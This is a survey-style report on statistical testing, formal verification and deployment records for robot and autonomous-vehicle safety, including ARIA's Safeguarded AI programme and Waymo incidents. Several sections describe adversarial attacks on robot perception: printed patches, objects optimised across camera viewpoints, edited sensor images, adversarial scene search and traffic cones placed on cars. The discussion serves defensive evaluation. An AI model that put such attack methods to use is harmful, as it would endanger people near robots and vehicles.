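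The same idea can estimate how often a generative model's random sampling produces a rare outcome. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) alter a model's parameters to make the outcome common, then weight the results to correct for the change. They tested this on more than 300 kinds of event, some as rare as one in a billion.

How many runs this saves depends on choosing Q well. If Q makes some type of failure rarer than it is in real use, the tests may miss it completely, and the estimate will look precise but be too low. Lorek, Nowak and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures*, warn that the variance of the estimate can be infinite, and that even a finite variance doesn't make an estimate from a limited number of runs reliable. The designer must also know P, which is rarely known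 in realistic tests of autonomous systems, according to *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026). For the cart, the designer would need to know the true distribution of sensor errors out to five standard deviations, where hardly anyone has data.

### Searching for failures

A developer who wants to fix failures rather than count them can search for them directly. In adaptive stress testing, a simulated adversary learns by trial and error which disturbances make the system fail, and gets a larger reward for failures that are more likely in practice. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes the method's best-known use, finding the most likely ways for two aircraft to collide despite a prototype collision-avoidance system.

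*Search-based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* (2026) compares guided search with random search. For three models used in a laptop-refurbishing robot, guided search produced failures in 26.3, 23.3 and 10.4 per cent of its tests, compared with 9.9, 6.4 and 1.5 per cent for random search. Guided search also found failures that needed smaller disturbances.

Such gains are easy to overstate. *DreamTest* (2026) uses a learned model of the environment to predict which tests will fail. It counts only new failures, because a search that starts from recorded failures may replay them.

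The 26.3 per cent reflects how good the search is at finding failures. It does not estimate the robot's failure rate in use, which could be far lower. A search that finds no failures is also hard to interpret, because the 3/n rule applies only to independent random tests.

### Stopping early

An engineer who looks at the results after every trial and stops as soon as they seem good will accept bad robots much more than 5 per cent of the time. Sequential tests allow such checks without raising the error rate. Snyder and colleagues' test, N-SCORE, decides whether a new controller is better than an old one. It keeps a running total X, which starts at 1, and updates it after each pair of trials:

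Xₙ₊₁ = Xₙ (1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀))

Here r₁ and r₀ are the new and old controllers' scores, from 0 to 1. ξ, also from 0 to 1, is like the size of a bet, and the test sets it before each pair of trials. If the new controller is no better, X doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The test therefore stops when X reaches 20 and declares the new controller better. With ξ fixed at 0.5, X reaches 20 after eight pairs in a row in which only the new controller succeeds.

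Snyder and colleagues applied N-SCORE to existing results from five real-robot tasks. The original plan used 500 trials, while N-SCORE needed 388 when it counted only success or failure, and 286 when it gave partial credit for finishing part of a task. In simulation, partial credit cut the number of trials from 2,000 to 598.

These savings apply to comparisons between controllers. A sequential test can reject a bad robot early, but it can't reduce the three million trials needed to show a failure rate below one in a million. In a bet that is fair when the failure rate is ε, each success can multiply X by at most 1/(1 − ε), so X takes about 3/ε successes to reach 20, as in the 3/n rule.

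### A few real trials and many simulated ones

Real trials are slow and simulated ones are biased. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, combine them by running n trials in both settings and N more in simulation only. The simplest version of their estimate is

μ̂ = (1/N) Σ f(xⱼ) + (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))

where f is the score in simulation and y is the score on the real robot. If the robot succeeds in 80 per cent of a large number of simulated runs, but in the paired trials it succeeds 78 per cent of the time in simulation and 70 per cent in reality, the corrected estimate is 72 per cent.

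One test of combining real and simulated trials used a real arm that picked up and moved about 120 different objects, mostly toy kitchen items. With 60 paired evaluations and 700 additional simulated ones, the 90 per cent interval for one controller's average score narrowed from 0.187 to 0.16. Real trials alone would have needed about a third more runs to reach the same precision, so the method saved over 25 per cent of the hardware work for that controller. It saved over 20 per cent for π0.

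More simulation improves the result only up to a point, because the correction still comes from a small number of real trials. In those two experiments, the correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.72 and 0.59. When the team limited π0 to three easier starting positions, the correlation fell to about zero and simulation gave no benefit. Simulators may also disagree with one another. *ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026), a paper from a robot-testing company, reports that a VLA succeeded in 97.65 per cent of runs in LIBERO but in none of 68 industrial scenarios in another simulator.

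An interval 0.16 wide is useful for judging average performance, but it is far too wide to show that a dangerous event is rare.

### The attacker chooses the case

All of these methods assume that future cases come from the distribution the tests represent. Littlewood and Strigini already warned in 1993 that a reliability figure belongs to a product in a particular environment, and that nobody knew how to carry it over to another. An attacker is an extreme change of environment. Write P for the distribution of scenes in the tests and A for the set of scenes the attacker can create. The two quantities of interest are

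the tested rate: the average of F(x) over x drawn from P

the attacked rate: the maximum of F(x) over x in A

where F(x) is the probability of failure in scene x. A bound on the average doesn't limit the maximum.

Suppose a team tests the cart with three million randomly chosen posters on the wall and it never crashes. The team can then be about 95 per cent confident that the failure rate for random posters is below one in a million. If one poster in ten million makes the cart crash, the tests had only a 26 per cent chance of including one. But an attacker who finds such a poster can print it and cause a crash on every run.

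Attackers can find failures that random testing rarely reveals. *Structuring Robotic Harnesses Through Adversarial and Collaborative Play* (2026) changed the scenes of 12 simulated tasks that robot programs already performed well. Random changes made a program fail at least two of three trials in 4.0 per cent of cases. An adversary that saw only the robot's movements reached 25.3 per cent, and the full version, which also reasoned about the program's code, reached 44.8 per cent. Testing with random changes alone would have underestimated the danger by a factor of about 11.

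### Declaring a distribution of attacks

One reply is to state which attacks the bound covers and sample from those. GS and colleagues do this for natural disturbances. They test a controller at each point on a grid of sensor and motor noise levels, compute a Clopper-Pearson bound on its failure rate there, and approve it only for noise levels where the bound is low enough. To show a failure rate below 5 per cent with 90 per cent confidence, each point needs 45 runs without a failure. For all the bounds on a 100-point grid to hold at once with that confidence, each point needs 135 such runs.

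An evaluator could replace the noise with random patches, badly placed knives or laser pulses. This works well for scenes that people also create through carelessness, because careless people don't search for the worst case. But an attacker has no reason to follow the declared distribution.

*SCARCE* asks a related question about language models: how often will a system fail if a share η of its users are attackers? If the failure rate is p₀ without an attack and p₁ under attack, the overall rate is

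(1 − η)p₀ + ηp₁

If attackers target one run in 10,000 and succeed 60 per cent of the time, they add 60 failures per million runs. For a robot that otherwise fails once in a million runs, attacks would then cause nearly all failures. This estimate may be enough for an insurer, but past trials can't establish η, the share of runs attacked, which could rise suddenly if someone posts a working adversarial patch online.

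### Testing against the strongest known attack

An evaluator can also run the best available attack algorithm against the robot in every trial. If the starting conditions are random and the algorithm makes a new attack each time, the trials are independent again and the usual bounds apply. After 100 such trials without a failure, the evaluator can say with 95 per cent confidence that this algorithm, given the same computing time, succeeds in at most 3 per cent of runs.

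Using a new attack in each trial is important because testing the same printed patch 100 times measures that patch's effect precisely but covers only one sample of what the algorithm can produce.

A low success rate per attempt may still be too high, because attackers can try again. With a 3 per cent chance each time, 23 independent attempts give a more than 50 per cent chance of at least one success. The bound also does not apply to better attack algorithms, such as the adapted ones that defeated the language-model defences.

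### Bounding a family of distributions

The last reply is to bound the failure rate for every distribution in a family around the tested one. If the total variation distance between the test distribution and the real one is at most δ, the failure rate rises by at most δ:

p_real ≤ p_test + δ

This bound follows from the definition of total variation, and it covers some attacks. If an attacker can tamper with at most 1 per cent of runs, δ is at most 0.01, whatever the tampering involves. But the bound applies to the average over all runs. The tampered runs may contain only scenes that never occur in the tests. For those runs alone, δ would then be 1, and the robot could fail every time without violating the bound.

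Another approach assumes that no scene is more than M times as likely in use as in the tests. The failure rate in use is then at most M times the tested rate. If M is 1,000, guaranteeing at most one failure in 1,000 runs requires a tested rate of at most one in a million, which takes three million trials to show. No value of M is large enough to cover a poster that never appeared in the tests.

Trials without an attacker can support a guarantee against one if a theorem connects the two cases. Kumar and colleagues proved such a smoothing theorem for controllers that have random noise added to everything they observe. If a controller with this noise completes 3,000 runs without a collision, its success rate without an attack is at least 99.9 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. If the attacker's changes over a whole run have a total size no greater than the standard deviation of the noise,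 the theorem guarantees a success rate of at least 98.2 per cent against every such attack, known or unknown. A printed patch exceeds that limit almost immediately.

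## Why a result about the model may fail on the machine

If a printed patch exceeds the limit assumed in the smoothing theorem, the theorem is still true but no longer applies to the robot. Proofs and simulations depend on similar assumptions, such as how hard the robot can brake and how much time passes between capturing a camera image and acting on it. Engineers have to measure these conditions because mathematics can't establish them, and the measurements can go out of date as the robot wears or moves to another building.

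### Carrying an error into a proof

A proof uses a model f̂ in place of the real dynamics f. Suppose engineers know that the model's prediction is never wrong by more than ε:

|f(x, u, w) − f̂(x, u)| ≤ ε

for every state, action and disturbance that the proof covers. The verifier can then replace each predicted state with a region of radius ε around it. The real next state lies somewhere in that region, so if no region touches an unsafe state, the model's error can't cause a violation.

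For the cart, three errors matter. It has to brake when the distance reading falls to

y = v²/2a + vτ + e

where a is the weakest braking, τ is the longest delay and e is the largest amount by which a reading can be too high. At 2 m/s, the distance grows as follows.

| What the proof allows for | Reading at which the cart must brake |
| --- | --- |
| Perfect brakes, no delay, exact readings | 1.00 m |
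| Worn brakes that deliver at least 1.6 m/s² | 1.25 m |
| Also a delay of up to 0.1 s | 1.45 m |
| Also readings up to 0.5 m too high | 1.95 m |

A cart that brakes at 1.95 m never hits the obstacle if all three limits hold. The drawback is that it stops 0.95 m short when the brakes are good and there is no delay or attacker.

Now suppose 1.6 m/s² was a guess, and the brakes deliver only 1.2 m/s² on a wet floor. In the worst case, the cart starts to react when it is actually 1.45 m from the obstacle, rolls 0.2 m during the delay and hits it at 1 m/s. The proof contains no mistake, so checking it again would not reveal the problem.

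The emergency-braking benchmark has the same gap. Akinwande and colleagues' equation for the car's motion includes a disturbance term, but the benchmark sets it to zero. Full braking always slows the car at exactly 7.93 m/s². If a wet road limited deceleration to 5 m/s², stopping from 30 m/s would take 90 m instead of 57 m. A rough calculation suggests that more than 1,000 of the 6,536 cells proved safe would then contain a state from which the car couldn't stop in time. The proof could easily allow for weaker braking, but fewer cells would pass.

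A measured bound is better than a guess, but it can still fail. If engineers record 99 stops and use the weakest as their bound, the next stop has at most a 1 in 100 chance of being weaker, provided that the 100 stops were equally likely to come in any order. If brake wear makes each stop slightly weaker than the one before, that condition doesn't hold, and the next stop will be weaker than the bound.

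One remedy is to check the assumption while the robot runs. Zheng and colleagues recommend writing a contract for each component that states the sensor quality, delays and conditions it relies on, and reporting an "unknown" or degraded status when those no longer hold. The cart could measure its deceleration at every stop. If it measured 1.2 m/s², lowering its top speed to 1.7 m/s would restore the guarantee. This works for gradual wear, but it doesn't help if someone pours oil on the floor just before an emergency stop.

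### Where the assumptions held and where they failed

Even simple machines behave differently from their models. The automated truck's acceleration differed so much from the commanded acceleration that the truck broke its safety limits. The wheeled robot's monitor had to look ahead 15 times as far as its proof required. Robot hands and legs are harder to model because they constantly make and break contact.

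Friction is a particular problem. In 2016, researchers at MIT used an industrial arm to push steel objects across several surfaces and recorded how they moved. Friction varied from place to place on the same sheet of material and changed with use. When the arm repeated a push that was the same as far as the equipment could measure, the object ended up in different places. A proof about pushing or grasping therefore has to cover a range of friction values, and a range wide enough to include the real values may be too wide for the proof to establish anything useful.

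Delays are easier to measure. In 2018, Google researchers found a delay of 15 to 19 milliseconds in the main control loop of a small four-legged robot. They added it to their simulator, along with a better model of the motors, and controllers trained there could trot and gallop on the real robot. A year later, a team at ETH Zurich trained a controller for a larger robot using an idealised motor model. The real robot's legs shook violently, which the team attributed to delays the model had left out. The team then trained a neural network on measurements from the real motors and used it in the simulator, and the resulting controllers worked.

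Those controllers also kept working through more than three months of wear from heavy use. During that time, the team added about 2 kg of equipment to the robot and fitted a drive with a spring three times as stiff, all without retraining the controllers. This is good evidence that learned controllers can tolerate a changing body, but it doesn't provide a value of ε, because nobody knows how much further the robot could have changed before it fell.

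A sensor fault destroyed the European Space Agency's Schiaparelli lander in 2016. During the descent to Mars, the unit measuring the lander's rotation stayed at its maximum reading for about a second. The navigation software combined this reading with other data and computed a negative altitude. It then released the parachute and ended the landing sequence while the lander was still about 3.7 km up. The agency later reproduced the failure by simulating the descent with the same sensor fault, but before the flight nobody had expected the fault to last so long.

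### How faithful the camera model is

The camera model is probably the weakest part of the proofs about the braking car. The grey images from this perception surrogate score 0.449 for similarity to images from the driving simulator, where 1 means identical. Akinwande and colleagues observe that the surrogate reproduces the average brightness but loses the structure of the scene. They also trained a more faithful surrogate for grey images, which scores 0.713, but the only version of the benchmark in which every cell has an answer uses the less faithful one.

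A low score need not invalidate the proof, because the controller doesn't use every detail of an image. What matters is whether the network reads the same distance from both images. If engineers could show that, for every real scene s, some setting z of the surrogate satisfies

|d̂(h(x, s)) − d̂(g(x, z))| ≤ η

where d̂ is the network's distance estimate, they could add η to the allowed reading error e. Akinwande and colleagues compare these distance estimates on unseen images, so they have measured the gap, but only on a sample from the simulator.

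Akinwande and colleagues cite a 2026 study of two-armed robots in which failures found in a learned world model also occurred on the real machine. This is some evidence that such models carry over to real robots, and it supports using them to search for failures. But a proof of safety requires that if the model contains no failure, the real robot has none either. That inference fails if there is even one type of image that the model can't generate.

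### Pixel limits and physical attacks

The usual mathematical threat model for cameras allows an attacker to change every pixel by at most a small amount:

|y′ᵢ − yᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

Researchers limit the change to each pixel to at most ε because verifiers handle this limit well, and because the attacks that first drew attention to the problem were faint changes to digital images. The limit describes a physical attacker poorly. A slight turn of the camera changes pixels by more than any useful ε, and so does a cloud that halves the brightness of a scene. To include a printed patch, ε has to cover the full range from black to white, which allows the attacker to produce any image.

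The model also overstates how much a physical attacker can control. It assumes that the attacker can change each of the 150,528 numbers in a 224×224 colour image independently, and usually that they can choose a new change for every image. An attacker using a sheet of paper has less control, because the sheet looks much the same from one moment to the next and its appearance depends on where the camera is.

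Whether a physical attack works can depend heavily on the camera's viewpoint. In 2017, researchers at the University of Illinois printed altered stop signs and filmed them from a moving car. The network misread some frames but recognised the sign in most, and the researchers concluded that such attacks were not a serious worry for self-driving cars. Later that year, students at MIT optimised a pattern over many viewpoints and printed it on a plastic turtle, which a network classified as a rifle from most angles. The Illinois result was correct for attacks designed for a single view, but it was little evidence about attacks designed to work as the camera moves.

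A more realistic threat model describes what the attacker does to the scene:

yₜ = h(xₜ, s(θ, pₜ, ℓₜ))

Here θ is the printed pattern, which the attacker chooses once, pₜ is its position and angle at time t, and ℓₜ is the lighting. The designer can then set limits in physical units. The sheet might be at most 18 cm square, stay at least 30 cm from the camera and move no faster than a person walks. A warehouse can help enforce these limits by inspecting what people bring in and fencing off the area near the robot, but it has no way to ensure that each pixel stays within 3 per cent of its proper value.

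The proof now needs a model of the camera that is accurate for every pattern θ, which current surrogates don't provide. The formula also leaves out some possible changes, such as oil on the floor, a knife on a cup and a spoken instruction. Sinha and colleagues describe an attacker who edits a caution sign out of the camera images so that a robot enters a dangerous area, but taking the sign down could have the same effect.

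Sinha and colleagues suggest hardware that authenticates sensor data or uses watermarks to detect false inputs. Such hardware would help against someone who injects a false signal between the camera and the controller. It can't detect a poster, because the camera records the poster accurately. Sinha and colleagues don't expect any set of defences to stop every new attack by a determined adversary.

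### Hazards that have no formula

Many of the hazards that general-purpose robots create, unlike collisions, have no agreed formula. Sinha and colleagues give the example of plastic left on a stove.

A designer might first define a state as unsafe if a plastic object touches a burner hotter than 100 °C. But this lets the robot leave a plastic box on a cold burner, where it melts when somebody later switches on the stove. A stricter rule could forbid plastic on any burner, but that would rule out a pan with a plastic handle and still permit a plastic bag on top of the toaster. A rule against putting anything on or near a source of heat would be easy to verify, but it would stop the robot from cooking.

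The box on the cold burner is like a cart that has hit nothing yet but is already too close to stop. We can identify such states for the cart from its stopping distance, but whether the stove is in one depends on who else is in the house and what those people are likely to do.

Sinha and colleagues place hazards on a spectrum according to how much context is needed to judge them and how long the harm takes to appear. A collision does harm immediately and can be judged mostly from geometry. The same robot movement that safely switches off a building's electricity during planned maintenance is dangerous at other times. Someone who asks a robot to clean the kitchen expects it not to mix bleach with ammonia, but probably won't say so.

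Writing all of this down as a list of rules is hopeless. A thousand household objects form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. Nearly all of these combinations are harmless, but somebody would have to find the dangerous ones, and many of those depend on circumstances as well as objects.

Even when a rule is correct, the robot has to be able to tell when it applies. If the rule mentions plastic, a neural network has to recognise plastic, and the proof then depends on that network. Some facts aren't visible. Sinha and colleagues mention a container whose lid somebody loosened earlier, which makes some grips unsafe, and spoiled milk, which a robot without a sense of smell can't detect.

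An attacker can exploit these gaps without deceiving any sensor about geometry. If someone fills a vinegar bottle with bleach, the robot still sees the bottle accurately. A collision filter could work correctly and still let the robot mix the bleach with ammonia.

Proofs are still useful in such a kitchen, because limits on speed, force and distance can be written as formulas. But a robot with a proved limit on how hard it can hit a person may still have no guarantee about what it serves them. Sinha and colleagues leave open whether one set of methods can eventually cover both kinds of hazard.

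### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Researchers disagree about how much proofs can establish about the physical world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, led by David Dalrymple, makes an ambitious proposal with three parts: a world model that describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification, and a verifier that shows that the system meets the specification in that model. The model need not be complete, but it should cover every effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of caution. The physicist Max Tegmark, in *Provably Safe AI*, goes further and argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as it is illegal to sell drugs without them.

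Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols and never to the world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used formal verification to show that the landing software was free of certain internal faults, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis that Dickson cites attributes about 20 per cent of the failure risk to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80 per cent of the risk.

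Dickson also argues that the worst AI threats are too complex to model, and that nobody could collect the data needed to start such a model. Deciding whether a new virus is harmful might require simulating a whole human body for years, but the state of the art in 2022 was simulating one very simple cell for 20 minutes. Dickson concludes that proofs will at best cover rough approximations of physical behaviour over short periods.

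One commenter replied that this was an objection to a proposal nobody had made. Checking whether a DNA synthesiser can produce certain known pathogens is a much narrower task than simulating a body. Steve Omohundro, who has written with Tegmark on provably safe systems, argued in the discussion below Dickson's post that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones to be verifiable. He added that the basic laws of physics for everyday conditions are already known, and that engineering disciplines have formal models based on them.

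Critics in the same discussion accepted some of this but doubted that it was enough. One argued that the models engineers use for friction or fluids are local approximations that rely more on measurements and generous safety margins than on fundamental physics. The MIT pushing experiment supports that view. Another said that proving a program behaves as intended is different from proving that it harms nothing else. The second proof requires a description of every way the rest of the world could be harmed.

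For robots, each side is right about different properties. A proof that the cart stops in time doesn't need an atom-level simulation of the brakes, because it can use a cautious value for braking deceleration, 1.6 m/s². Dickson's argument about complexity therefore has little force against this proof. Dickson's first objection still applies, since that value comes from measurements and may be wrong. No such value exists for a kitchen robot, and the critic's distinction between intended behaviour and harm to everything else becomes the main obstacle there.

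Better theorem provers don't remove that obstacle. In 2024, Omohundro reported that several experts expected AI to prove theorems at PhD level by 2026, with safety applications to follow. AI has since passed that level. But proving theorems doesn't establish how slippery a floor is or what counts as harm. As proofs become easier to produce, more of the risk lies in the assumptions and specifications, which people have to check. Zac Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to build verified software but argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that it can't replace other work on AI safety.

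### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The programme began in 2024, with Dalrymple as its first director, and aimed to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. Controlling physical systems was central to the plan.

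In November 2025, ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme moved £18 million from specialised AI models to general tools for modelling and verification. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that AI models had improved faster than expected, so there was less need to pay for specialised ones. The programme later dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications and made cybersecurity its first priority, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The first-round projects continued.

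Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect infrastructure such as power grids. An earlier US military project is a good precedent. Its verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real machines, including a helicopter with a crew, according to Ammann in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026. As with the Mars lander, the proofs covered the software but not the flight.

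The programme has so far produced mostly theory and early tools. In September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* listed more than a dozen theory projects, some of them closed, meant to contribute to a common language for world models, specifications and proofs. The applications the programme supported include mathematical models of pharmaceutical supply chains, based on interviews with more than 80 people in the industry. The University of York received £460,000 to study, in simulated environments, how large AI models could be used safely in automated driving.

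None of these is a guarantee for a physical robot. Ammann's plan still allows for one, since it describes a main controller with a monitor and a backup whose combined behaviour is certified, though it mentions "robotics in human environments" only in a list of possible applications. The programme's change of course is weak evidence against physical guarantees, because ARIA attributed it to the speed of AI progress and the quicker feedback in software. But because of that change, the programme may not have tested the idea on a robot when it ends in late 2027.

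## What deployed robots and vehicles show

Daily use exposes robots to conditions that proofs and tests may have left out, such as slippery floors, odd objects and hostile people. Driverless taxis have by far the longest record. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, with far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had on the same streets. People have set these cars on fire and stopped them with traffic cones. But crash records don't show whether anyone has tried an adversarial patch or a laser on a car in service, so the mileage is very weak evidence that the cars would withstand such an attack.

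### The driverless-taxi record

Waymo's driving software relies heavily on learned networks, which take in data from cameras, lidar and radar. Waymo publishes its own crash rates next to an estimate of the rates for human drivers.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82 per cent fewer |
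| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82 per cent fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95 per cent fewer |

The last row is based on about three Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 expected of human drivers over the same distance.

The Waymo figures come from crash reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car-safety regulator. The human figures come from police reports and mileage data for the same areas, excluding freeways and giving more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. Drivers don't report about 32 per cent of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human rate in the first row to compensate, but not the rates in the other two. The figures include crashes regardless of who caused them. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano,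 Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles, used the same approach.

Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which car insurers fund, checked the comparison using a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the written account of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, they counted 64 Waymo crashes that met this test. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68 per cent fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. Injury crashes were 81 per cent less common, very close to Waymo's own figure.

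The advantage varied by city, from 76 per cent fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco. In Austin the rate was 3 per cent higher, but that figure is based on only two Waymo crashes. The mileage data still came from Waymo. Other companies publish little or no mileage data, so outsiders cannot calculate a comparable rate for their cars.

### Disputes about the comparison

Driverless cars often have nobody inside to injure, which explains some of the difference in injuries but probably not most of it. Of the 64 crashed Waymos in Teoh and colleagues' study, 31 were empty, and Waymo now drives nearly half its California miles without a passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). However, Waymo says that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and the airbag rate is lower by the same 82 per cent. Its cars also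 had 93 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

The average human crash rate includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a lower rate doesn't show that a self-driving car drives as well as a careful person. Teoh and colleagues defend the comparison because it reflects how people really drive, but add that a lower crash rate doesn't by itself make a deployment safe.

Professional drivers may be a harder standard to meet. In July 2026, a New York group reported that Waymo had fewer injury crashes than the city's for-hire cars but a higher rate of serious ones. The newsletter writer Andrew Miller said that claim was wrong. Waymo says no public data cover both the crashes and the mileage of taxi fleets across a wide range of crash types. By its count, its cars had been in only about three serious crashes anywhere, so reclassifying one or two could change the result considerably.

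Deaths are rarer still. When Waymo was giving 50,000 rides a week, Koopman estimated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that it would need perhaps 20 years without a death to show it was no worse than an average US driver. The fleet has since grown quickly, giving about 357,000 rides a week in California alone in September 2026. It has now driven about as far as Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that figure assumes no deaths, and Waymo cars have been in fatal crashes. In one, in January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough to judge deaths separately.

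### What a software update does to past miles

Koopman's estimate also assumed that no update ever adds a defect, but a Waymo software release dated 20 August 2025 added one. Waymo's cars normally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and try not to block buses. The release changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. Some cars then stopped for a school bus, incorrectly determined that they were blocking it, and drove past while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out.

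According to Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), this behaviour appeared only with that release. NHTSA noted when it opened an investigation that the system had passed 100 million miles in July. Those miles came before the release, so they could not have revealed the fault. Waymo found the first known case, from 22 September, by monitoring its cars. It sent out a correction between 5 and 17 November and recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

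Violations continued after the correction. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children and sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether the bus's signals were active. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

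In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the recall had been adequate for 2,895 Waymo vehicles, because most of the incidents came after the correction (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, 2026).

Waymo pools the miles from all its releases, arguing that this is normal in vehicle-safety research and that splitting them would leave too few crashes to analyse. The miles from a single release would support a much weaker safety claim than the pooled miles do. Suppose a release drives 20 million miles before it is replaced. Human drivers would have about four serious-injury crashes over that distance. If the release has none, the upper limit on its rate, at 95 per cent confidence, is 0.15 per million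 miles. That limit is below the human rate of 0.21, but it is 15 times the rate of 0.01 that Waymo reports for all releases together.

Waymo's low crash rates, pooled over many releases, are still good evidence that its engineers usually catch dangerous changes before the cars go out, but those rates don't set a limit on how bad the next change could be.

### Situations that testing missed

Waymo's published comparison covers only surface streets, and its cars had trouble on freeways in autumn 2026. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that they entered closed lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November and three more times on 9 November. The next day, a Waymo tried to overtake police cars that were slowing traffic and drove briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked it.

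California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November. The department said the company's cars had kept entering areas where people were working despite earlier corrective actions, Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Nobody was hurt, but the cars' own safeguards had failed to keep them out of these areas. Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide and recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles, but it does not yet have a permanent fix.

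A second recall on the same day concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo had obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had finished updating the software before it filed this recall.

A whole fleet can make the same mistake because every car runs the same software. On 11 December 2023, a Waymo in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that was being towed backwards at an angle. A few minutes later, another Waymo hit the same truck. Waymo told NHTSA that the odd angle had caused its software to mispredict the truck's path. Two human drivers might also have misjudged it, but their errors would have been more independent. If an attacker sets up a scene that fools one car, it may well fool the others.

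Fallbacks have failed too. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The Cruise car braked but still hit her. It then misclassified the crash as a side impact and pulled over as designed. Pulling over is safe after most minor crashes, but the pedestrian was under the car, which dragged her about 6 m. Cruise stopped driverless operation later that month and recalled 950 cars in November.

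On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to remote staff for confirmation. According to Waymo, so many cars sent requests at once that the replies were delayed, and cars blocked junctions until the company suspended the service.

An investigation does not always indicate a fault. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo vehicle struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica. The child had minor injuries, according to Waymo's report to NHTSA. Waymo said the vehicle had braked from about 17 to under 6 miles per hour before the impact. Investigators will have to judge whether 17 miles per hour was too fast near a school at drop-off time.

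### Factories, warehouses and humanoids

Records for other robots are much sparser. US employers must report any work injury that involves a hospital stay, an amputation or the loss of an eye. A North Carolina State University study of these federal reports for 2015 to 2022 found 77 robot accidents, of which 54 involved fixed robots and 23 involved mobile ones. The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health counted 41 robot-related deaths from 1992 to 2017. Most involved fixed robots that struck a worker, often during maintenance. Most of the robots in these counts probably repeated programmed movements, so the figures are weak evidence about the safety of learned controllers.

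The federal injury reports are also incomplete. They leave out most employers in states that run their own programmes, such as California and Michigan, as well as less severe injuries and near misses. A search for the word "robot" misses any report that calls the machine something else. Above all, nobody publishes how many hours robots work near people, so the 77 accidents can't be converted into an accident rate.

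Individual cases can still reveal hazards. In November 2023, a robot arm that lifted boxes of peppers in South Korea grabbed a technician who was inspecting it and crushed him against a conveyor belt. Police suspected that it had misidentified him as a box. In December 2018, an automated machine punctured a can of bear repellent in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey, and 24 workers went to hospital. A filter that prevents collisions with people would not have prevented the puncture.

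Much of the public information about humanoids comes from videos and lawsuits. In November 2025, a former head of product safety at the US company Figure AI alleged in court that a malfunctioning robot had cut a gash about 6 mm deep in a steel refrigerator door beside an employee. The company denied the allegations. NHTSA's reporting order covers only vehicles, so a near miss like this one, if it happened, need not appear in any comparable public database.

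### People who interfere on purpose

The best-documented physical attack on driverless cars requires no knowledge of machine learning. Fortune (2023) reported that activists in San Francisco promoted a "Week of Cone" in July 2023 to protest against a planned expansion of driverless taxis. They placed traffic cones on the bonnets of empty cars. According to Mission Local, Waymo and Cruise cars stopped because they treated cones as signs of an emergency. KQED reported that a car stayed stopped until someone removed the cone, and attributed dozens of cases over a few months to the activists.

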